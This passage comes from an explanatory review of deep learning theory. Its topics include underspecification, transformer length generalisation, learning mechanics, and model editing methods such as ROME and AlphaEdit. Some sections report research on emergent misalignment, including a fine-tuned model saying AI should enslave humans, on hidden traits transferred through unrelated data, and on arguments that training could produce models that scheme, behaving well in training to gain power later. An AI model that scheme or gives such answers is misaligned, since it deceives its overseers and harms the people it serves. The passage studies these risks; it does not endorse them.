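Even if some network does well on both sources, training may produce a different one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with similar test scores. Those models may behave differently on other inputs.

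They illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics. Early case numbers determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is now the number of days a person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits both β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2. About 15% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 1.5% with the second.

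For image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pre-trained on 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy and the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
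| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied settings) | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The copies are almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but the ResNets' accuracy varies over twenty times as much on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly predicted which copies would be most accurate on corrupted images. The differences on ObjectNet are small in absolute terms, so underspecification matters much more for some shifts than for others.

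The team found similar variation in models closer to practical use. Ten eye-disease classifiers differed more from one another on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. One hundred language models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 at judging whether sentences have similar meanings, but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

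Underspecification is a problem for theory because a bound on average error for data from the training source can be equally tight for two models that behave differently on other data. It differs from a flaw in the data that affects every copy of the model, such as the surgeon's ink marks in some photographs of skin cancer, which any accurate model will learn to use.

### When transformers handle longer inputs

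To predict how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs, we need to know which of the solutions that fit its training data it tends to learn. The best-developed example is length generalisation, where a transformer trains on short inputs and has to solve the same task on longer ones.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to inputs longer than those it was trained on if three conditions hold. A single setting of the weights must solve the task at every length. The solution must be a simple program in RASP-L, a language whose operations a transformer can easily carry out. The training data must also rule out any shorter program that would fail on other inputs. RASP-L programs can compare positions or step to a neighbouring one, but cannot do other arithmetic on positions.

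The conjecture matched the results on seven tasks. Transformers could handle inputs longer than those in training when counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol and copying sequences without repeats, all of which have short programs. Those trained to count sequences of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect at 150. Transformers failed on longer inputs for addition, parity and copying sequences with repeats, tasks for which Zhou and colleagues found no simple program. On addition and parity, they did no better than chance when inputs were only five tokens longer than in training.

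More convincingly, Zhou and colleagues changed the tasks and predicted the effect. They had the transformer write sums starting from the last digit, so that each carry depended on the digit just written, and added markers to show which digits belonged together. In most runs with training on more than 40 digits, the transformer could then add 50-digit numbers, even with the longest possible carries. With the markers but the usual digit order, a transformer trained on random sums did not generalise to such carries. Having the transformer write down the running parity also helped it compute parity for longer inputs. When the task was to find the most common symbol, they added written steps that seem natural to people but require a longer program, and performance got worse.

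Because failing to find a program does not prove that none exists, *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses C-RASP, a precisely defined language for counting symbols and comparing the counts, with limited use of positions. The paper considers a learner that, for each n, picks one of the simplest transformers that are right on every input up to length n/2. Simplicity is judged by a penalty on layers, precision, weight size and attention between distant positions. If the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer is right on every input up to length n once n is large enough.

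The proof works by elimination. The C-RASP program gives an upper bound on the penalty, and only finitely many algorithms have penalties within that bound. Every wrong algorithm fails at some input length, so the training inputs eventually rule it out.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the transformers covered by their theorem cannot perform some tasks, such as copying arbitrary strings. In these transformers, the first N symbols can affect later calculations only through an amount of information proportional to log N. Specifying the number of a's among 1,000 symbols takes about 10 bits, but copying a random string of 1,000 bits requires all 1,000.

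They tested the theory on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Transformers trained on lengths up to 50 succeeded at lengths 101–150 on the 13 and failed on the four. One of the failed tasks was to decide whether the most recent letter other than e, in a string of a's, b's and e's, was a b, which takes only one bit of memory. All of these tasks are in TC⁰, so the expressivity limits for fixed-depth transformers would not have predicted which ones failed. The team chose training settings that worked well up to length 100, so the successes show what a well-tuned transformer can do.

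*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive account its authors know of. But its theorem does not specify how long the training inputs must be, and it assumes that the model fits every short input perfectly and that training includes a penalty not used in ordinary training. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) extends the approach but still assumes an idealised learner. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations together. The C-RASP theory also applies only to tasks with an exact rule, which most uses of language models lack.

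### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change how a model responds to quite different inputs. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

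Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class did not either. So learning to write flawed code was not enough to cause the broader change, and the apparent intention behind the code mattered.

In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified a direction in the model's activations that they linked to a toxic persona. Strengthening it produced misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced them. This suggests what fine-tuning changes in the model, but it doesn't explain why training produces that change rather than a narrower one.

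Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied that preference. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and added a penalty for changing the answers on other topics. The resulting models gave bad advice only about medicine, so a narrow solution exists. But the broad solution achieved a lower loss for the same size of weight change, and random disturbances to the weights damaged it less. This resembles the preferences for small norms and flat regions in simpler models. Nobody has derived from theory why becoming generally harmful should take a smaller change than becoming harmful only about medicine.

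In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow task to try to reach other solutions. They found no strong case of better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. They also found that a model's activations on the evaluation questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards, so the pre-trained model seems to influence where the misalignment appears.

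### Learning a trait from unrelated data

Training data can also change a model's behaviour without containing examples of that behaviour. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a language model, the teacher, a prompt saying that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the numbers alone. In one experiment, the student went from naming the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time to over 60%. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning, and it usually failed when teacher and student were built on different models.

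Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem for a teacher and student with the same initial weights, θ₀. The teacher takes one small gradient step, a, that lowers some loss L, such as a loss for not preferring owls. Let J(x) be the derivatives of the outputs at input x with respect to the weights, the same gradients that define the neural tangent kernel. The step changes the teacher's output at x by about J(x)a. The student then takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With learning rate η, it moves by

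b = η · average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)a

The inner product of the two steps is

a·b = η · average of ‖J(x)a‖²

The dot product a·b cannot be negative. If it is positive, a small enough student step also lowers L, because a points in the direction in which L falls fastest. This holds for any inputs x, including number sequences.

Suppose a model has two weights and the teacher's step is (0.03, 0.04). If J(x) is (1, 0), the teacher's output rises by 0.03, and with η = 1 the student's weights change by (0.03, 0). This reduces L by 36% as much as the teacher's step does. If J(x) is (4, −3), the teacher's output does not change, so the student's weights do not change either.

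The theorem does not predict the size of the effect, and it does not cover many steps, large steps or models that start from different weights. It also assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's full outputs, whereas a language model student is usually trained only on sampled tokens, which the researchers have filtered. In the owl experiment, the teacher's preference came from a prompt, so its weights had not changed and there was no step a.

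Another of Cloud and colleagues' experiments was closer to the theorem's conditions. They trained a small network to classify MNIST digits, then trained a student with the same initial weights to copy the first network's three extra outputs, which had nothing to do with the digits. The student was trained only on images of random noise, but it classified more than half of the test digits correctly. The experiment still didn't match the theorem's conditions exactly, because both networks took many training steps.

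*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect in language models to LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure, so outsiders cannot easily check whether LoRA explains Cloud and colleagues' results on GPT models. The theorem does not depend on LoRA, so if the effect disappears without LoRA, the push that the theorem guarantees must be too weak to explain the original results.

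### Counting possible goals

Some researchers have tried to infer the goals of future AI systems from how many goals would fit the training data. Joe Carlsmith discusses this reasoning in *Scheming AIs* (2023), where "scheming" means performing well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. He considers a somewhat better-than-human model that has coherent goals, understands its situation, and was trained with standard methods on varied, long tasks. He gives a probability of about 25% that scheming would be a substantial reason for such a model's good performance.

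According to the counting argument, many goals would give a model a reason to scheme, because power helps with almost any long-term aim, and far fewer would make it behave as its developers intend. The argument's conclusion is that training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which the variety of scheming goals is a reason to take the possibility seriously, without assuming that every goal is equally likely.

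In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same counting argument would predict that neural networks never generalise. Nearly all the functions that fit a training set fail on new data, yet trained networks usually do well.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that we should count programs or settings of the weights instead of functions. This is a fair reply, because networks with random weights are biased towards simple functions. But we would then need to know that scheming takes up more of the weight space than good behaviour, and we can't infer that from the number of possible goals.

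Another reply is that networks avoid overfitting only because engineers found ways to prevent it, and that engineers have no such methods for scheming yet. Experiments by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues weaken this reply, since networks kept most of their generalisation without regularisers. The experiments don't refute it, however, because engineers had also chosen the architectures and optimisers because they worked.

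To see which step is missing, we can write the odds as a product:

odds of scheming = (scheming goals / other goals) × (average chance of reaching a scheming goal / average chance of reaching another goal)

Both factors concern only goals that fit the training data. If there are a million scheming goals for every non-scheming one, the first factor is a million. But if training is a million times less likely to reach each scheming goal, the two kinds of goal are equally likely overall. The second factor is the inductive bias, and nobody knows its value for goals. *counting arguments in ai safety* makes the dependence on this bias explicit by stating the conclusion only "absent any strong reason" to expect otherwise. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out treating all possibilities as equally likely by default, because a learner that did so could not generalise.

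The first factor is uncertain too, because it depends on how we divide up goals. If we split "wants money" into "wants dollars" and "wants euros", we count more goals, even though the model hasn't changed.

Belrose and Pope's comparison shows that a large count is not enough, but it leaves open whether the second factor favours the goals developers want. A schemer and a well-meaning model could behave identically on inputs from the training source, so success on those inputs would not distinguish them.

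Experiments can measure the bias in simple cases. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported training an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. The goals "get the coin" and "go to the end" fitted the training data equally well. When they moved the coin after training, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. When they placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often.

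## Do researchers expect a general theory?

Researchers disagree about whether deep learning will have a general theory, partly because they want different things from one. Simon and thirteen colleagues made the most optimistic case in April 2026, when they argued that a theory is already emerging and named it learning mechanics. The group includes Arthur Jacot, who helped introduce the neural tangent kernel, and Jeremy Cohen, who helped identify the edge of stability.

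### Learning mechanics

In physics, mechanics works out how forces move objects. Learning mechanics would work out how gradients move a network's weights. It would not follow every weight, just as a theory of gases does not follow every molecule. Simon and colleagues want to predict averages over many weights or examples, such as the test loss or the sharpness. They offer five lines of evidence that this is possible, each with a counterpart in physics:

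| Evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified models with exact solutions | deep linear networks | the hydrogen atom |
| Informative limits | infinite width | a gas of infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | scaling laws | Kepler's laws |
| Theories of training settings | learning rates that transfer between widths | the Reynolds number, which predicts turbulence |
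| Behaviour that different systems share | similar representations in different networks | different materials that behave alike near a phase transition |

A small example shows what a law of learning can look like. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, a and b. Under gradient flow, each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so da/dt = bg and db/dt = ag, with the same g in both. This means a² − b² stays constant, because its rate of change is 2abg − 2abg = 0. If training starts at a = 1.73 and b = 0 and ends with ab = 2, the final weights must be a = 2 and b = 1. We can find them without following the path of training, much as conservation of energy gives the speed of a falling ball. Similar laws hold in nonlinear networks wherever we can change the weights smoothly without changing the network's function, for instance by scaling up the weights into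 a ReLU unit and scaling down the weights out of it by the same factor.

Theory can also replace some trial and error. If an engineer doubles both the learning rate and the batch size and halves the number of steps, SGD follows nearly the same path. Theorists explain this by treating SGD as a continuous random process. For Adam, they predict that the learning rate should instead grow in proportion to the square root of the batch size.

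Simon and colleagues argue that behaviour shared by very different networks probably has a simple cause. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. The evidence about internal representations is less clear, because how similar two networks' representations look depends on how we compare them.

The group lists ten open problems and expects theory to solve them within a decade. One is whether deep learning minimises some measure of complexity, and if so which. Theorists have precisely described the bias towards simple functions only in highly specific settings. Another is how to predict scaling exponents in advance. Both gaps are large because they concern which function training produces and how quickly its error falls.

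### Is generalisation already explained?

Wilson argues that older theory explains much of what people find mysterious about generalisation. In his view, a model that can represent almost anything need not overfit, provided that it is biased towards simple solutions among those that fit the data. He calls this a soft inductive bias, and he thinks it was a mistake to believe that we must restrict a model to stop it overfitting.

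His main example is a polynomial with many terms and the loss

data fit + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1, so higher powers cost more. Take three points on a line, (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any odd power of x fits them exactly. If γ is 2, the cheapest exact fit gives x a coefficient of 0.75 and divides the rest among x³, x⁵ and so on. If γ is 100, x gets 0.9999, and the curve is almost exactly the straight line. Yet the same polynomial can bend to fit pure noise if the data require it. In Wilson's experiments, a 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, on simple and complicated data and for every size of training set.

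The formal part of the argument uses the compression and PAC-Bayes bounds. Unlike VC dimension, these bounds can take different values for a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels.

Whether this accounts for benign overfitting depends on the definition. Wilson uses the term for a model that can fit pure noise but still generalises when the data have structure. His polynomial and the networks in the random-label experiments both do this. Bartlett and colleagues studied a stronger form, in which a model reproduces wrong labels with almost no harm to its other predictions. Wilson's Gaussian process gets steadily worse as more labels are wrong, so its overfitting looks tempered rather than benign in that stronger sense.

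For double descent, Wilson uses a measure called effective dimensionality:

Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and α is a constant. If a model has two eigenvalues of 100 and 98 of 0.01, and α is 1, its effective dimensionality is about 3, although it has 100 parameters. In his experiments, this number rises until the model can just fit the data, then falls along with the test error. But his linear example is a favourable case, because each feature is a noisy copy of the correct answer. In the earlier calculation with independent features, the test error never fell as low in the second descent as in the first.

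The bounds are also weaker evidence than they appear. Wilson cites an upper bound of 16.6% on the error of a CIFAR-10 classifier, from *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), which he wrote with Lotfi and others. The team trained a network on part of the data and computed the bound on the rest. They found that almost all of the learning happened while training on the first part, which the bound does not cover. The bound is therefore close to an ordinary held-out test. With a million weights and 25,000 held-out images, their formula adds only about 2.4 percentage points to the measured error. Lotfi and colleagues concluded that bounds of this kind do not explain learning.

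When they chose the prior without using any of the data, the bound on the CIFAR-10 error rate was 58.2%. That is well below the 90% for guessing, so it shows that the compressed network learned something. On ImageNet the equivalent bound was 93.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing.

Wilson thinks networks can generalise fairly well without any bias from the optimiser, and cites the guess-and-check experiments. This view is defensible because the guessed networks did far better than chance, but SGD from a standard initialisation did even better in Peleg and Hein's test on two digits.

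A more basic problem is that we cannot work out from the bounds what trained networks are biased towards. Wilson suggests that one kind of model works on so many tasks because networks and real data are both biased towards short programs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that good generalisation requires a universal inductive bias, and calls for research into how far successful architectures have one before training. But gradient descent has great difficulty learning the parity of a large hidden subset of 100 bits, even though this function can be described in little more than 100 bits. The bias of trained networks must therefore be narrower than a preference for short programs.

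Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood. He calls it an open question why larger networks end up more compressible. He also thinks neural networks are unusually good at learning representations, and that their solutions are connected in a surprising way. If we train a network twice from different starting points, a simple path usually connects the two results. The training loss stays near zero along this path, even though the networks on it make different predictions.

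So Wilson disagrees with Simon and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. Simon and colleagues accept that a preference for simple functions is probably an important part of the answer, and want to know how training produces it. Wilson is satisfied with a bound that can be computed for the trained network and that tracks its test performance, while Simon and colleagues want to derive that performance from the training process.

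### Has the new programme lowered its ambition?

A reviewer on the forum LessWrong was not convinced by Simon and colleagues. *Quick Paper Review* argues that theorists have mainly used learning mechanics to explain results that experimenters had already found. The main practical success is µP, the set of rules for transferring learning rates, and the reviewer thinks engineers could have found those rules by experiment or with a toy model. The reviewer also reports hearing from engineers that academic theory of this kind has not helped them with large language models, though this evidence is second-hand. µP did work in Yang and colleagues' large-scale test, but that does not show that developers rely on it.

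The reviewer also argues that learning mechanics, even if it succeeds, will fall short of a theory of deep learning, because it does not try to identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned. That is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks.

Simon and colleagues accept the limitation. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology, and they expect to need all three. The two sides agree about what learning mechanics would cover but disagree about whether that is enough to count as a general theory.

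A few days later, the reviewer partly retracted the criticism after reading more of the research on mean-field limits. The reviewer had thought of µP as the invention of one brilliant person, but now saw that it grew out of earlier work on how signals pass through random networks, and so belonged to a tradition with cumulative progress and confirmed predictions. The reviewer still thought theorists were far from explaining why SGD generalises, why particular architectures work or which features a network will learn.

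A commenter on the original review concluded instead that if sophisticated theories of training have so little to offer on language models, most of the complexity may be in the data. The reviewer replied that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, learning requires a suitable learner as well as suitable data, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of text. The scaling experiments support a theory that covers both the learner and the data, because the exponents changed when Barkeshli and colleagues changed the data and also when they changed the training settings.

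The reviewer also asked why we should expect an adequate explanation to exist. Simon and colleagues address a milder doubt, that decades of effort should have produced a theory by now. They point out that deep learning's success is recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that experiments are easy to run. These are reasons to keep looking, but they don't show that a simple theory exists.

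### Rival foundations, or none

Hoogland (2023) rejects classical learning theory more completely in *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*. He objects to its assumptions, limits, metrics and objectives, and expects a useful replacement to build on singular learning theory. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* goes further and calls singular learning theory a "non-negotiable prerequisite" for any theory of deep learning.

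The random-label experiments support part of the criticism, because they show that the usual measures of complexity fail. The claim that singular learning theory is the right foundation is harder to defend. The theory describes a Bayesian learner with many examples, and such a learner would find the hidden parity that gradient descent misses. It also describes which solutions a network's prior favours, but doesn't explain why those solutions suit real data. Simon and colleagues regard this research as a different route to the same goal. The case for singular learning theory as the foundation would be much stronger if researchers could use the learning coefficient to predict, before training, which solution SGD will reach.

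Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, wrote in 2022 that he strongly suspects no full theory of deep learning exists. In the same essay, *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, he distinguishes prediction from explanation. Ptolemy's Earth-centred model had many adjustable parts and predicted the planets' positions better than Copernicus's first model did. But Copernicus's model was simpler, and later astronomers could build an explanation on it. In physics, one theory sometimes gives both the best predictions and the best explanation, but Barak notes that researchers in many other fields have to choose between them.

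He thinks different aspects of deep learning need different approaches. Mathematically, training is like fitting a curve to data, but in other ways it is more like teaching a student, who can learn a skill from many different textbooks and apply it to new problems. As evidence, he describes joining the early layers of a network trained without labels to the later layers of one trained with labels. The combined network worked almost as well as the originals.

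Simon and colleagues cite research by the same group as evidence of universal behaviour, and therefore as a reason to expect a theory. The experiment is compatible with both views because it shows only that two training methods led to similar representations. To know whether a simple law produces these representations, we would need a theory that predicts them.

Even if researchers agreed on what to call a theory, they would still disagree about two things. Wilson expects most of the preference for simple functions to come from the architecture and its size, whereas Simon and colleagues expect the details of training to explain it. Researchers could test this by comparing SGD with other ways of fitting the same data, at the same loss and on larger tasks than two digits. They also disagree about whether one set of principles can cover different kinds of behaviour, which Barak doubts. That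 doubt would be much less plausible if the same equations predicted a new network's loss, its features and the skills it carries over to other tasks.

### Would a theory make AI safer?

Simon and colleagues give three main reasons for wanting a theory: scientific understanding, better engineering and safety. On safety, they argue that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly. They also think people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand themselves, even if AI helps develop it. They reply to the worry that AI will do this research first, but the reviewer found this the weakest reply in the paper, mainly because of doubts that existing theory is useful.

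Most of the successes so far help engineers choose training settings, which makes safe and unsafe models alike cheaper to train. The reviewer later said that µP has little direct relevance to safety and is mainly evidence that theory can achieve something. Averages are also a poor guide to rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous on one request in a million, its average failure rate rises by only 0.0001 percentage points.

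The reviewer sees more value in simple models of superposition, which led to sparse autoencoders, a tool that at least one leading AI company now uses in production. This dispute is partly about credit, because Simon and colleagues recommend simplified models that reveal something about large networks, whichever field they come from.

Simon and colleagues' best argument about safety is based on interpretability. Researchers in that field often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's activations, or that a small part of the network handles a particular task. If theorists could derive when these assumptions hold, engineers would know when to trust tools that depend on them. Simon and colleagues list that derivation among their open problems.

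## How far can an edit to the weights be trusted?

Retraining a language model to correct one outdated fact takes a lot of computation. Model editing changes only a small part of the trained weights, and is meant to correct the fact while leaving everything else the same. Whether this works depends on where the network stores the fact and what else those weights do, and no general theory of deep learning yet explains either.

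### A layer as a memory

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, rank-one model editing (ROME). ROME changes one weight matrix, W, in the small network that processes each position separately within a transformer layer. This matrix turns a list of activations, k, into an output, v = Wk, which the layer passes on. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory, with k as the key and v as the value it retrieves. In a sentence about the Space Needle, the key is the activations at the last token of "Space Needle", and the value carries properties of the tower, such as its location in Seattle.

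To move the tower to Paris, ROME computes an average key k₁ for it over a number of random preceding texts. It then searches for a value v₁ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v₁ − Wk₁)(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

where C measures how keys vary and overlap in a sample of Wikipedia text. Of all the changes that map k₁ exactly to v₁, this one has the smallest total squared effect on the sampled keys. The output for any other key k changes by

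(v₁ − Wk₁) · (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The fraction measures the overlap between the two keys, so an edit's side effects grow with overlap. Suppose W and C are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and we edit W to map the key (1, 0) to the value (0, 1). The key (0, 1) has no overlap with (1, 0), so its output stays the same. The key (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6, so its output changes by 0.6 times (−1, 1), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives the same fraction for a series of edits, each of which adds a disturbance to every stored fact whose key overlaps with the edited one.

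The overlap is largest for other questions about the same subject. A token in these models receives information only from earlier tokens, so the key for "Space Needle" is the same whether the sentence goes on to ask about its city, its height or its architect. ROME therefore relies on the search for v₁ to find a value that changes the city and nothing else. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) illustrates a failure in which an edited model tends to give the new answer even when the prompt says "is not". This may also be due to the order of the tokens, because the layer produces the new value before the model reaches the word "not", and the search never required later layers to be able to negate it.

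Meng and colleagues tested single ROME edits on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts to insert. After the edits, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of 7,500 cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the facts just as reliably, but the right answer had the higher probability for only 40.4% of the similar subjects.

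### Does a fact have a location?

Meng and colleagues used an experiment called causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. They then restored the original activations at one position and layer at a time. Doing this at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Edits also generalised best in the middle layers, and they took this agreement as evidence that these layers store the facts.

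Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the agreement holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion weights) already predicted correctly, traced each one, and edited it separately at each of nine layers. If edits work by overwriting a stored fact, they should work best at the layers where tracing locates it. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

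Part of the reason may be that edit success varied little, since ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues found similar results when they measured paraphrases or neighbouring facts, and when they tried to erase a fact instead of replacing it. Across five versions of the editing problem and four editing methods, tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variance in edit success.

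They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to do so. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what another contributes. If layer 16 adds 5 to the score for "Seattle", an edit in layer 6 that adds 10 to the score for "Paris" changes the answer but leaves layer 16's contribution in place. A differently worded question that depends less on the edited layer could then bring the old answer back. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the fact was stored, and doesn't show that the old fact is gone.

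### Protecting other knowledge

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reduces side effects by removing the part of an update that would act on a chosen set of keys. Suppose we want to protect the key (0.6, 0.8) in the toy example. The part of (1, 0) perpendicular to it is (0.64, −0.48). If we build the update from this vector, scaled so that (1, 0) still maps to (0, 1), the protected key's output does not change. But the key (0, 1), which the first update left alone, now gives (0.75, 0.25). If we protected that key too, no direction perpendicular to both would remain, and we could not make the edit.

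In a real layer, the directions perpendicular to every protected key form what Fang and colleagues call the null space. They estimate it from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. The guarantee covers keys in this sample and combinations of them, so a fact has no protection if its key lies in a new direction. Even for the sample, the guarantee is approximate, because real data rarely leave a direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. They compute the null space only once, so facts inserted by earlier edits are protected by a penalty on disturbing them, which is a weaker safeguard.

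After AlphaEdit made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads many edits over several layers. On facts about similar subjects, which the edits should leave unchanged, the model scored 89.5% before editing, 67.9% after AlphaEdit and 51.6% after MEMIT. AlphaEdit's null-space constraint helps a good deal, but it does not fully protect the facts most similar to those being edited.

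### Why keys overlap

If a layer stores more than d facts and each key has d numbers, the keys have to overlap, as token vectors do in superposition. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), by Nichani and colleagues, proves that with random, overlapping keys, a d × d matrix can store d² facts, up to logarithmic factors.

Let W be the sum of vᵢkᵢᵀ over N facts, where the keys kᵢ and values vᵢ are random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. Looking up one key returns the right value plus every other value multiplied by its key's overlap with the first, which is about 1/√d. This interference has a length of about √(N/d), but because it points in a random direction, it adds only about √N/d to the score of any one wrong answer, while the right answer scores about 1.

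With d = 2,500 and 100,000 facts, the interference is about six times as long as the right value. But a typical wrong answer scores only about 0.13 and the highest about 0.6, so the right answer still scores higher. With a million facts, the highest wrong score would be about 2, and most lookups would fail. In experiments by Nichani and colleagues, the number of weights needed, d², grew in proportion to N log N. The proven guarantee is stricter and, according to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026), requires d² to be much larger than N(log N)⁴.

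*Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) notes that strictly perpendicular representations do not make the best use of a memory's capacity, so a model that uses its capacity well stores facts in a way that makes edits interfere with one another. The calculation also suggests that an edited memory could keep giving right answers while interference builds up, then start to fail once the highest-scoring wrong answer overtakes the right one. We can't calculate that point for a language model, because its keys are not random and its later layers use the whole output, including the interference.

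### Thousands of edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, looked for such a limit by applying up to 10,000 edits in sequence. This is how often each model preferred the new answer:

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
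| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |

This score compares two answers, so chance alone would give about 50%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have used up the null space. That would not explain why GPT-J recovered, since another 5,000 edits should not restore the ones it had lost. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. Other tests give stronger evidence of the decline in Llama 3 8B. After 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.1. It also became worse at identifying which requests it should refuse.

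After 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, where 99.8% of edits succeeded and the score on similar subjects fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. It failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, with scores of 48.9% and 45.3%. Gemma 2 rescales the output of the edited network before adding it to the running total, which breaks the assumption that the layer adds exactly the chosen value. This plausibly explains the failure on Gemma 2, but Suresh and Hariharan did not test it by removing the rescaling. Phi-3 scored 46.4% even before editing, so the test may not suit that model.

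*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports that on a newer model, Qwen3-14B, AlphaEdit's success rate on edits to the model's sentiment falls from 78.9% after 1,000 edits to 63.1% after 10,000. The paper proposes a rival method and calls these rates "projected", so they need independent confirmation.

### Does the model use the new fact?

Most of these scores measure only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead tested edited models on ordinary questions that they had got wrong before the edit. With the usual evaluation, six editing methods had an average success rate of about 96% across three open models. When the models had to write their own answers, the average was 39%. ROME's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 98.7% to 69.1%.

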